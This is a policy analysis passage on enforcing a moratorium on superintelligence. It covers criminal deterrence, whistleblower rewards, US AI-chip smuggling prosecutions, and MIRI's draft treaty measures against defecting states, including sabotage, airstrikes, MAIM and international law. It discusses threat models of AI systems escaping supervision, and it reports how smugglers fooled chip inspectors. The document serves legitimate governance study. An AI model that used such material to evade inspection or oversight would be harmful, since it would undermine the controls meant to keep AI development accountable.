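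The staff he needs are probably easier to deter. Suppose a specialist could earn £1 million a year in lawful work or £3 million a year on a forbidden two-year project, so that she would gain £4 million by joining. If she faced a 30% chance of a ten-year sentence, she would lose three years of freedom on average. Joining would make sense only if she valued a year of freedom at less than about £1.3 million, even before counting the damage to her later career. Many people in her position would refuse. Scher and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced models, so a founder who could not recruit enough of them would make slow progress even if he had little fear of prison himself.

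This is an argument for making some ordinary employees liable, which the US bill apparently would not do. The UK draft makes nearly all of them liable, but it sets the same maximum sentence for a technician as for a founder. A moderate sentence that staff expected to serve might deter them as well as a life sentence that no judge was likely to impose.

### Punishing the early steps

Once a superintelligence exists, its developer may be too powerful to arrest, or the courts may no longer exist. A law that punished developers only for completing such a system could therefore rarely be enforced against anyone who broke it, so the expected penalty would be close to zero however severe the sentence.

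The penalty has to fall while the police can still enforce it, so the early steps must themselves be crimes. This also improves the odds of detecting a crime. Suppose a project takes twelve months and inspectors have a 10% chance of finding it in any given month. If the work is illegal from the first day, they have a 72% chance of finding it before it ends. If only the finished system is illegal, they may have nothing to charge anyone with even if they find the project in the second month.

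Criminal law already punishes preparation in other areas, such as conspiracy to commit a murder that never happens. But a moratorium that does the same will punish some people whose work would never have led to a superintelligence. Punishing them is easier to justify for a training run above a clear limit than for a vaguely described line of research.

Early punishment can also remove the reason to stop. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970), the economist George Stigler pointed out that if minor and serious crimes carry the same penalty, a person who has committed the minor one faces no extra penalty for going on to the serious one. Economists call the remedy marginal deterrence, meaning that each further step towards the worst outcome should carry a heavier penalty. The UK draft does this badly, because someone who begins automated AI research faces the same maximum sentence as someone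 who completes and releases a superintelligence. Judges would have to consider any steps the offender took to limit the risk, which gives a frightened developer some reason to stop. Parliament could make that reason much stronger by setting a low maximum sentence for anyone who stopped voluntarily and handed over the work.

### Certainty and severity

Becker's idea that certainty and severity are interchangeable has done poorly in criminologists' tests. Daniel Nagin's review of the research, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), found much more consistent evidence that people respond to the chance of being caught than to the length of the sentence. For example, putting more police in places with a lot of crime usually reduces it, while lengthening already long sentences seems to add little deterrence. In Florida, the expected sentence for a serious crime rises sharply when a young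 offender turns eighteen and moves to the adult courts, but *The Deterrence Effect of Prison* (2009), by David Lee and Justin McCrary, found that offending hardly fell at that birthday.

One explanation is that people give less weight to the distant future. If an offender gives each year 10% less weight than the one before, a ten-year sentence counts as about 6.5 years and a twenty-year sentence as about 8.8. Doubling the sentence therefore increases its deterrent effect by only about a third, whereas doubling the chance of conviction doubles it. Many offenders also don't know the sentence for their crime.

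Most of this research concerns burglary, violence and drink-driving, often by young men acting on impulse. AI executives plan for months and employ lawyers who can tell them the exact penalty, so severity would probably influence them more than it influences a burglar. They are also watched much more closely, because investors, journalists and intelligence agencies are interested in their largest projects. But there are too few leading developers for a statistical study to show how they would respond, and the potential gains are far larger than any criminologists have studied.

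The finding about very long sentences seems the safest to apply to AI developers. Replacing a fine with a real prospect of five years in prison would change an executive's calculation a good deal, but raising a twenty-year sentence to life probably would not. If the UK draft deterred developers more than the US bill, better inspections would be a more likely reason than its longer maximum sentence.

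Research on corporate crime also favours inspection. In *What Works?* (2016), Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues combined earlier studies and found mixed results for single measures, such as a new law or a punishment, but a significant deterrent effect where authorities used several together. Much of this evidence comes from regulated industries in which the same companies deal with the same inspectors for years, as large AI developers would under a moratorium. However, a company that built superintelligence could hope to multiply its turnover, a far larger gain than the small fraction of turnover a company typically saves by breaking a pollution rule.

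### Dissolving a company

The threat of dissolution would deter an established company far more than any fine in the UK draft, which has no dissolution clause. If the company in the earlier example is worth £200 billion to its shareholders, a 15% chance of losing all of it cancels out the average gain of £30 billion. The £3 billion fine would not cancel out that gain even if conviction were certain. Shareholders would have good reason to question a project that put the whole company at risk. The threat means little to a start-up or a shell company, whose owners can form another, and it depends on prosecutors and judges being willing to carry it out.

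The fall of Arthur Andersen shows why the threat of dissolution might not deter an AI developer. Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as an investigation approached. Prosecutors charged the firm itself with obstructing justice in March 2002, and a jury convicted it in June. The maximum fine was $500,000, but a firm with a criminal conviction could not audit public companies, and clients began leaving as soon as they heard about the charge. Andersen had about 28,000 employees in the United States, most of whom had never worked on Enron's accounts. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had not properly told the jury that it had to find awareness of wrongdoing, but by then Andersen had no business left.

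American prosecutors later made much more use of deferred prosecution agreements, in which a company pays a penalty and promises to reform, and prosecutors drop the charge if it does. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett found in *Too Big to Jail* (2014) that prosecutors charged individual employees in only about a third of the cases they settled in this or a similar way. The fear of repeating Andersen may be exaggerated. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), Gabriel Markoff found no publicly traded company convicted between 2001 and 2010 that had failed because of its conviction. Andersen was unusually fragile because its business depended almost entirely on its reputation and its licence to audit.

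An AI company that lost its right to do AI work would be in much the same position. But a government might depend on the company's models for defence or public services, and ministers would hesitate to shut down a company that hospitals and banks relied on. If executives therefore expected a court to dissolve only one convicted company in five, the chance of conviction needed to deter them in the example would rise from 15% to 75%.

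Dissolution can also spread the danger, because researchers who lose their jobs may take what they know to a rival or another country. A court would have to ensure that the company's chips went only to supervised sites and that nobody kept a copy of its models. A more believable threat might be to cancel the company's permission to train AI and force it to sell its other businesses, along with their staff. The guilty company would still lose nearly everything, but most of its employees and customers would lose much less than Andersen's did.

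### Confession, rewards and concealment

If certainty of punishment matters most, a government deters more by persuading insiders to talk than by lengthening sentences. Competition authorities have long experience of this, because companies fix prices in secret. In 1993 the US Justice Department began promising immunity to the first member of a cartel that confessed before an investigation started, and applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The economist Nathan Miller studied twenty years of American cartel cases in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) and found that discoveries increased around the time of the change, then fell below their earlier level. That is what one would expect if the policy first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones.

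Each member of a cartel fears that another will confess first. A forbidden AI project may belong to a single company, but the people and firms involved in it can still have the same fear. Under the UK draft, an investor, a cloud provider or a senior engineer could earn leniency by informing before they came under investigation. Each would know that the others could do the same, and that they might lose the chance by waiting.

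Paying whistleblowers can also encourage them to come forward. In health care, American law often gives informants a share of what the government recovers. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, found that employees exposed 41% of large corporate frauds in that industry, compared with 14% in others. The draft protects whistleblowers but does not pay them. Even 1% of a £2 billion fine would be £20 million, enough to compensate an engineer for never working in the industry again. But rewards also attract false and exaggerated reports, which would add to the inspectors' false alarms.

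Large projects are the most exposed to informants. If each of 300 employees had just a 1% chance of reporting a project, and they decided independently, there would be a 95% chance of at least one report. With 20 employees, the chance would be 18%. A founder could choose loyal staff and tell most of them very little, but keeping researchers ignorant of each other's results would slow the work.

Harsh penalties can discourage developers from confessing. Suppose a developer discovers that her model can automate AI research and believes she has a 20% chance of being caught if she hides it. If the sentence is twenty years, hiding the result means an average of four years in prison. Reporting it is in her interest if she would get one year for coming forward, but not if she would get five. Raising the maximum sentence encourages reporting if people who come forward are still treated leniently,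 but encourages concealment if their sentences rise too. A law with long sentences therefore needs to include a firm promise of leniency from the start. The UK draft leaves the terms to later regulations and offers self-reporting only to people who took the prescribed precautions, so someone who had been careless would still have a motive to hide a dangerous result.

### What chip smuggling reveals about deterrence

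US export controls on AI chips are the closest thing to a real test of whether such threats deter. They cover the same hardware as a moratorium would, the profits from breaking them are large, and a wilful violation carries up to twenty years in prison, the same maximum as in the Sanders-Casar bill. They have not deterred everyone. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. At roughly $31,000 each, 140,000 H100s would cost about $4.3 billion.

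The agency responsible for stopping this, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, is small. Its 2025 budget of about $191 million covered controls on every kind of sensitive technology. Grunewald and Fist reported that it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, although smugglers send many of the chips through Malaysia and Singapore. The FBI and customs investigators also work on these cases.

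Prosecutors have become much more active since the middle of 2025. By December 2026, five of the American cases had 14 defendants in total, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The table lists the main cases. Where it gives only a charge, the claims remain allegations. The amounts cannot meaningfully be added together, because some are the value of chips or servers and one is a sum of payments.

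| Case | Amount | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|
| Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, Los Angeles | Tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips | Charged August 2025; maximum 20 years |
| Alan Hao Hsu and Hao Global, Houston | At least $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported | Both pleaded guilty October 2025; maximum 10 years for Hsu |
| Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, Houston | More than $30 million of equipment seized | Charged December 2025; maximum 10 years for Gong and 20 for Yuan |
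| Janford Realtor, Tampa | $3.89 million in payments | Four people charged November 2025 |
| Super Micro servers, New York | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million of them allegedly diverted to China | Three people charged March 2026; one has since pleaded guilty, one denies the charges and one is at large; maximum 20 years on the main charge |
| Greg Lui, Los Angeles | More than $300 million of servers | Arrested October 2026; could face more than 20 years |

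The U.S. Department of Justice announced the charges against Geng and Yang. In *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, Dennis (2026) reports the Tampa payments and writes that agents stopped a shipment of 50 H200 chips. But Maruccia writes in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that the same 50 chips reached China.

Hsu's case is one of the most informative because he pleaded guilty. He had acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the country without a licence, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*, so he did not act out of ignorance of the law. He sent his first shipment in November 2024, and agents stopped another in February 2025 and arrested him in May. That is fairly quick for a financial or customs investigation, but prosecutors think about $50 million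 worth of chips had already reached China. For $50 million, a developer could buy around 1,600 H100s, which could reach the MIRI treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week.

The Super Micro case suggests that people will go to great lengths to deceive inspectors. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia bought the servers and had many of them repackaged in unmarked boxes for China. When a Commerce Department inspector was due, two brokers allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reported that one of the brokers, Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty to conspiracy and obstruction charges. Inspectors enforcing a moratorium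 would evidently need to switch machines on as well as count them.

Sun's alleged partners are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond, and Chang is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Liaw is next due in court in May 2027 and Sun is due to be sentenced in September 2027, more than two years after most of the alleged shipments. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself, and the company says the indictment has not affected its operations. Its lawyers may be right that it knew nothing, but a rival would learn little from the case about whether American courts would punish a large technology company.

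Lui's case has been slow too. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes a purchase of 27 servers for about $7.6 million, which prosecutors say went to China through Kuala Lumpur. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* dates the shipments to 2023 and 2024, at least two years before his arrest. It also quotes Nvidia calling smuggling "a losing proposition". If the allegations are true, that may prove correct for Lui, but it is not obviously correct for the buyers, who have been able to use the servers in the meantime.

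Sentences so far are well short of the maximum. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The extra day matters because federal prisoners can earn time off for good behaviour only on sentences longer than a year. In an older case, Yi-Chi Shih, an engineer who schemed to obtain chips with military uses for export to China, received 63 months after a seven-week trial, the U.S. Department of Justice announced. Two cases are too few to show what a typical smuggler should expect. But if smugglers expected a one-in-five chance of conviction and a year in prison if convicted, the average penalty would be about ten weeks, which is little compared with profits of millions of dollars.

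#### Mixed signals from the government

A president's dealings with chipmakers and foreign governments could easily complicate prosecutions under a moratorium, as they have in Houston. In December 2025, on the day prosecutors there announced the charges against Gong and Yuan, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved customers in China. Defence lawyers argued that Trump's discussions with Nvidia and China might help prove their client's innocence, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). In June 2026 the judge ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished White House records. He soon withdrew the order but delayed the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reported.

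The charges concern exports in 2025, before Trump's announcement, so the change of policy should not excuse them. But it does weaken deterrence, because someone who thinks the government may soon permit what it now forbids will worry less about conviction. An American president can also pardon federal crimes. A moratorium introduced by one administration and disliked by the next would have the same weakness. Developers might well gamble on a change of government, particularly if a trial was unlikely to finish before the next election.

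#### How much the record can prove

Nobody knows what share of smuggling these prosecutions represent. Investigators have probably found a large part of the trade if smugglers moved only 10,000 chips in 2024, worth about $310 million, but little of it if they moved several hundred thousand. The number of cases is growing, which could reflect better policing or more crime. Court records also don't show the people whom the controls deterred. The price of smuggled chips in China might be a better guide to deterrence, since sellers who feared prison would charge a higher premium to take the risk.

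Smuggling also differs from building a superintelligence in ways that would partly help a moratorium. A smuggler can mislabel a box of chips and be done with them in weeks, while a developer has to keep thousands of chips running in one place. Smugglers' customers are in China, beyond the reach of American courts, but a company training a forbidden model in California would be within reach of the police throughout. But an AI developer would have more to gain from breaking the law. Smugglers hope to make millions of dollars, while a developer might hope for hundreds of billions and far more power than a smuggler could gain.

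Prosecutors have also said little about buyers who got chips without using smugglers. A CBS News investigation found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had obtained advanced Nvidia chips and then leased or sold them to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence, according to EconoTimes. That should make it harder to give a false destination, because an official would examine the buyer before the chips left. But the rule exempts buyers with headquarters in the United States, so a Chinese-owned company might still avoid it by basing itself there.

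## What could be done about a state that defects?

Prosecutors and licensing officials can stop a company only if their own government wants it stopped. When a government runs the forbidden project itself, or protects it, other governments have to act. The MIRI draft treaty sets out the steps they could take, from a written question to, if nothing else works, an air strike.

### From suspicion to response under the MIRI treaty

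Suppose American analysts suspect that another member state has hidden an AI data centre on a military base. Under Article XI, the United States would raise the matter with that government and inform the treaty's Executive Council and the head of its technical body. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. If the explanation did not satisfy the United States, it could ask the Council for help, including a challenge inspection.

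If the Council found a violation, it could require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions. The United States and China could each veto an inspection or a finding of violation.

Article XII lets any member take protective action, without waiting for the Council, if there is "credible evidence" that a state, whether or not it has joined, is doing or about to do forbidden work aimed at superintelligence. The member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its hardware. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and except in an emergency the member must first try milder steps such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Members have no duty to enforce the ban on non-members, as MIRI explains in its summary, but they must help with other members'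 reasonable efforts to do so, or at least not impede them.

Less evidence is needed than it first appears, because Article II presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to create a superintelligence. A government that secretly trained a weather model above those limits would therefore meet that part of the test, and only the rule that the response must be necessary and proportionate would protect it.

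Scher and colleagues hope the deadlines are short enough that members will wait for a ruling before using force. But 10,000 H100 chips could finish a prohibited run in 28 hours, before the accused government had to acknowledge the question. The most dangerous cases would probably count as emergencies, in which the treaty doesn't require members to take other steps first.

Article XII also includes safeguards against abuse. A member that takes protective action must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the action to change a regime or annex territory. Other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action, and the Council reviews each one afterwards. However, the United States or China could veto any criticism of an attack it had carried out.

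A state may leave the treaty with 12 months' notice. During that year it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it can still face protective actions after it leaves. A government leaving to build a superintelligence would be unlikely to comply, so its notice would mainly serve as a warning.

An earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its articles on disputes and protective actions are nearly the same as the later draft's, but it would put an International Superintelligence Agency in charge, with a 15-member council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A majority of the council could order an inspection or find a violation, even if the United States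 or China objected. The later draft gives both countries a veto, which makes the treaty easier for them to sign but much harder to enforce against them.

### The case for a defensive coalition

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a wartime alliance between rivals. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together, and Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, backed the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. MIRI argues that American and Chinese leaders would also put their rivalry aside and make large sacrifices if they came to see superintelligence as a comparable threat. At the peak of the Second World War, the United States spent more than 40% of its annual output on the war.

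MIRI thinks that threats would not be enough, because some governments and companies may believe so strongly in the rewards of superintelligence that nothing would deter them. In its view, the coalition therefore has to make superintelligence impossible to build. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five states keep their bombs, but MIRI's agreement would ban superintelligence for everyone, including the states that enforce the ban.

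MIRI admits that the threat may seem unclear and is not external in the way that a hostile army is. This seriously weakens the comparison with the Greek alliance against Persia. The Greeks faced a visible army from outside their alliance, whereas each member of an AI coalition would suspect the others of secretly building dangerous AI. Wartime alliances also tend to break up when the danger recedes, and a successful moratorium might make the danger look smaller every year.

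### Withholding benefits, chips and trade

The mildest response is to deny a defector the benefits of membership. MIRI proposes letting members use the coalition's data centres for socially useful work, and having richer members give poorer ones technical assistance and help with monitoring costs. Members would also refuse to import AI services from countries outside the agreement.

This works if a government wants those benefits more than the forbidden project. A small state might make more money by hosting companies that had fled the moratorium, since 10,000 chips rented at $2 an hour each would bring in about $175 million a year. A state that makes chips could build its own data centres. A nuclear-armed state racing for military reasons would have little interest in borrowing someone else's data centres.

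Cutting off the defector's access to chips should do more. The coalition would stop selling chips and chipmaking machines to the defector, and cloud companies in coalition countries would stop renting it computing power. MIRI expects the defector's existing stock to shrink as chips wear out. The embargo requires nearly every important supplier to take part, including SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which dominate the market for the fast memory AI chips need.

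An embargo would come too late if a small state already had 1,000 H100s, worth about $31 million. A training run on those chips could reach the treaty's upper limit in 12 days, long before they wore out. Smugglers could probably supply 1,000 chips, since even the lowest estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024 was 10,000.

Chip denial is especially useful against a nuclear-armed state with no advanced chip industry, such as Russia, because nuclear weapons cannot replace the missing chips and the coalition does not have to attack anyone. It is much less useful against states that make chips. China is trying to reproduce every step of the supply chain, and although MIRI describes its progress as slow, an embargo would give it more reason to continue. Chip denial would also be much less useful if the United States defected, because American companies design most of the chips.

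Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign the treaty, because China claims the island and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is outside the NPT too, but lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear sites under an agreement with the agency and the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips. If Taiwan refused, the coalition could withhold new chipmaking machines and spare parts, but that would endanger the coalition's own supply of chips.

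Broader economic sanctions have a mixed record. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues, in the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), judged about a third of 204 cases at least partly successful. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape examined the 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition and accepted only five.

North Korea left the NPT in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and has kept its weapons through nearly two decades of UN sanctions. The sanctions legally bind every UN member, but several countries have violated them, as *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) acknowledges. Iran's case is more encouraging. In 2015 it accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions, though the United States abandoned the deal three years later.

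Sanctions seem better suited to bargaining for inspections than to stopping a training run, which may take only days or weeks. They hurt small trading states most, unless a large neighbour keeps them supplied. Sanctions on a chip-producing state would also hurt everyone who buys its chips. A nuclear-armed government can endure prolonged sanctions with less fear that an invasion will follow.

### Sabotage

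If a state won't stop, its rivals could try to sabotage its AI project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes sabotage that could escalate from cyberattacks and the corruption of models to the destruction of data centres and chip supply chains. Its historical examples include Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. Germany never built a bomb, but sabotage was only one of its programme's difficulties. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the efforts to stop it.

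MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives several reasons to expect that sabotage would delay an AI project but not end it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could restart from a saved copy. A worm designed to destroy hardware would have to work on different kinds of machines run by different organisations, and operators could switch off the power before it spread. Stuxnet, the worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached.

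Suppose a training run needs 30 days, and an attack destroys three days' work every ten days. The developer makes seven days' progress in each ten, so the run takes about 43 days. To halt it, saboteurs would have to destroy work as fast as the developer did it. In the war games that MIRI's analyst attended, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly.

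Sabotage is most likely to work against a small state, which has fewer sites and probably weaker security, but the saboteurs still need a way in. A chip-producing state can replace broken hardware. A nuclear-armed state might mistake an intrusion into its military networks for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. It could also retaliate against the coalition's data centres and power grids.

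### Armed attack

An air strike can destroy chips that a cyberattack would only disable temporarily, and large data centres are easy targets. Armed forces have already hit some. Microsoft reported in *Defending Ukraine* (2022) that Russia had targeted a Ukrainian government data centre in an early cruise missile attack. In March 2026, while Iran was retaliating against American and Israeli attacks, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Amazon.

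These attacks show how much the owner of an attacked data centre can preserve, although they were not attempts to stop AI training. Ukraine had moved government data to data centres elsewhere in Europe, and its ministries kept working. Amazon advised its customers to shift their work to other regions. A bombed AI project would similarly keep its model if it had stored a copy elsewhere. But it would lose its chips, which would be hard to replace under a moratorium. A strike would therefore achieve most if the coalition was already denying the state new chips.

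The attackers also have to find the chips. A thousand H100s use less than a megawatt before cooling, so a government could put them in a tunnel. A small state might be unable to defend its data center, but bombing it could also destroy hospital records or a foreign company's property. Bombing a nuclear-armed state could start a nuclear war, and fighting in Taiwan or South Korea could cut off the supply of chips that the moratorium still allowed.

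Yudkowsky accepted that danger in an article for TIME in March 2023. He called for governments to shut down all large clusters and cap training, with no exceptions for their own armed forces. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He argued that a superintelligence built with anything like present knowledge would kill everyone, including the people of the country that built it, so the members should fear a violation of the moratorium more than a war between nations. In a passage that *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* reproduces, he added that allied nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs. He wanted governments to be willing to strike even if the country hosting the datacenter had nuclear weapons, but he was not asking anyone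 to use such weapons first.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that he was asking people to fear a hypothetical disaster more than the nuclear war his policy might cause. Whether he is right depends on the probabilities. Suppose a nuclear war would kill two billion people, a superintelligence would kill all eight billion, and a strike has an even chance of preventing the superintelligence for good. If the project has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the strike saves 400 million lives on average, which outweighs any risk of nuclear war below 20%. If the chance is 0.1%, the strike saves four million on average, and even a 0.3% risk of nuclear war is too high.

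For a single run just above the MIRI limit, the lower figure seems closer, since developers had trained at least 50 models of that size by mid-2025 without killing anyone. Yudkowsky's best reply is that the threat protects the whole moratorium and that nobody knows which run will be the fatal one. If governments let the first violation pass, others will follow. That is a good reason to respond to every violation, but it does not show that each one is worth risking nuclear war.

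### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States might also restrain one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe a system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a state close to superintelligence endangers its rivals, because it might dominate them if it keeps control of the AI, and everyone might die if it loses control. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished. Since each government knows this, none has much to gain by trying to build superintelligence.

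The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter each other by threatening devastating punishment. But MAIM relies mainly on what strategists call denial, persuading a state that its project will fail. Denial is usually the more stable kind of deterrence, but it works only if failure is nearly certain. MIRI argues that sabotage that only delays a project will not deter a government that expects to dominate the world or fears that its rival will. Its rivals would then have to threaten targets unconnected with AI, and MAIM would come to rely on punishment.

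Another objection is that nobody knows exactly what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He thinks these AIs would need months to produce a superintelligence, so rivals would have time to notice and disrupt the work. MIRI doubts that rivals would have that long, and points out that a state could approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic in 2026 supports this objection, because it was gradual and there was no obvious day on which a rival should have acted.

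Rivals would also struggle to see what was happening. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that the stability of such a system depends on whether each side can see enough of what the other is doing and is able to sabotage it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't see. The argument is not entirely circular, since a state could base its demand on something visible, such as the construction of a huge data centre. But that would mean moving the red line from automated research to computing power, which is roughly what MIRI recommends.

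The danger of escalation is harder to address. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat physical attacks as a last resort, after covert sabotage and open cyberattacks. Escalating gradually gives the other side chances to back down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that AI projects will become highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. Those earlier steps would then be useless, and deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone.

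Critics also doubt that governments would act in time. One is Peter Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. He, Oscar Delaney and David Abecassis argue that powerful states may lack the foresight to consider aggressive measures against a racing rival, according to *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defence of MAIM in AI Frontiers. That essay replies that security officials will understand the stakes. Once AIs are designing their successors with little supervision, even the racing state's allies would have reason to fear a loss of control.

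MAIM is probably more convincing as a forecast of how frightened governments might behave than as a substitute for a treaty. Its supporters are right that a state may not tolerate a rival building something that could destroy it. But without agreed limits and inspectors, a government could attack a harmless project by mistake or miss a dangerous one.

### What international law allows

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent, so a moratorium would not bind a country that never joined. Members could usually still refuse to sell that country chips, because states have no general duty to trade, though trade agreements may limit such refusals.

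The UN Charter prohibits "the threat or use of force" between states, except in self-defence or in military measures that the Security Council endorses, as Carayannis and Draper note in an article on superintelligence and war. Destructive sabotage may also count as force. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), an influential but unofficial study of cyber warfare, classifies Stuxnet as a use of force.

The Security Council could solve much of the problem because its binding decisions apply to every UN member. It imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006 even though the country had left the NPT. But a resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or Britain. The Council could authorise action against a small state without powerful allies, but not against any of those five, which include the two countries with the most advanced AI companies, the United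 States and China.

That leaves self-defence, which Article 51 of the Charter preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers take this literally, while others allow a state to strike first if an attack is imminent. The latter rely on the Caroline case of 1837, in which British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed a steamboat supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Few governments accept a right to use force against a threat that might develop years later.

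Training a superintelligence fits none of these versions well. The government doing it might not intend to attack anyone, and the main danger might be an accident. Article XII of the MIRI treaty asserts that self-defence may require pre-emptive action because the threat is so large and could develop so fast. Members can agree among themselves to accept this, but the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. A member might also withdraw its consent just before it was attacked, and a state outside the treaty would never have consented.

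### Osirak and Iran

Two attacks on nuclear programmes show how governments have treated such claims. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Israel said it was acting in self-defence because Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter but imposed no sanctions on Israel.

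The raid destroyed the reactor but may have made an Iraqi bomb more likely. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that Iraq had been drifting towards a nuclear weapons capability without a firm commitment. After the attack, Saddam Hussein began a secret weapons programme that had more staff and money and relied on enriching uranium instead of on a reactor. A government whose AI data centre had been bombed might likewise switch to small hidden clusters and research into more efficient training.

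Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later, partly to disable an enrichment plant built inside a mountain at Fordow. Israel again claimed self-defence, and the United States said it was also defending Israel. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic, in *Is Israel's Use of Force Against Iran Justified by Self-Defence?* (2025), argued that the public evidence did not show an imminent Iranian nuclear attack. Russia and China condemned the strikes, but the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. The Security Council passed no condemnation, and the United States could have vetoed one.

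The law on pre-emptive attack has not clearly changed since 1981, but states with powerful allies seem to face milder political consequences for such attacks than they did then. An American or Chinese strike on a small country's data centre might therefore go unpunished even if most lawyers thought it illegal. It would also set a precedent that other governments could cite to justify strikes based on weaker evidence.

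How far the 2025 strikes set Iran back is still disputed. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon soon said up to two years. In August, Scher cited the strikes as a precedent but said he did not know how effective they had been. Iran had suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July, and inspectors could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, so they evidently did not think the first strikes had been enough.

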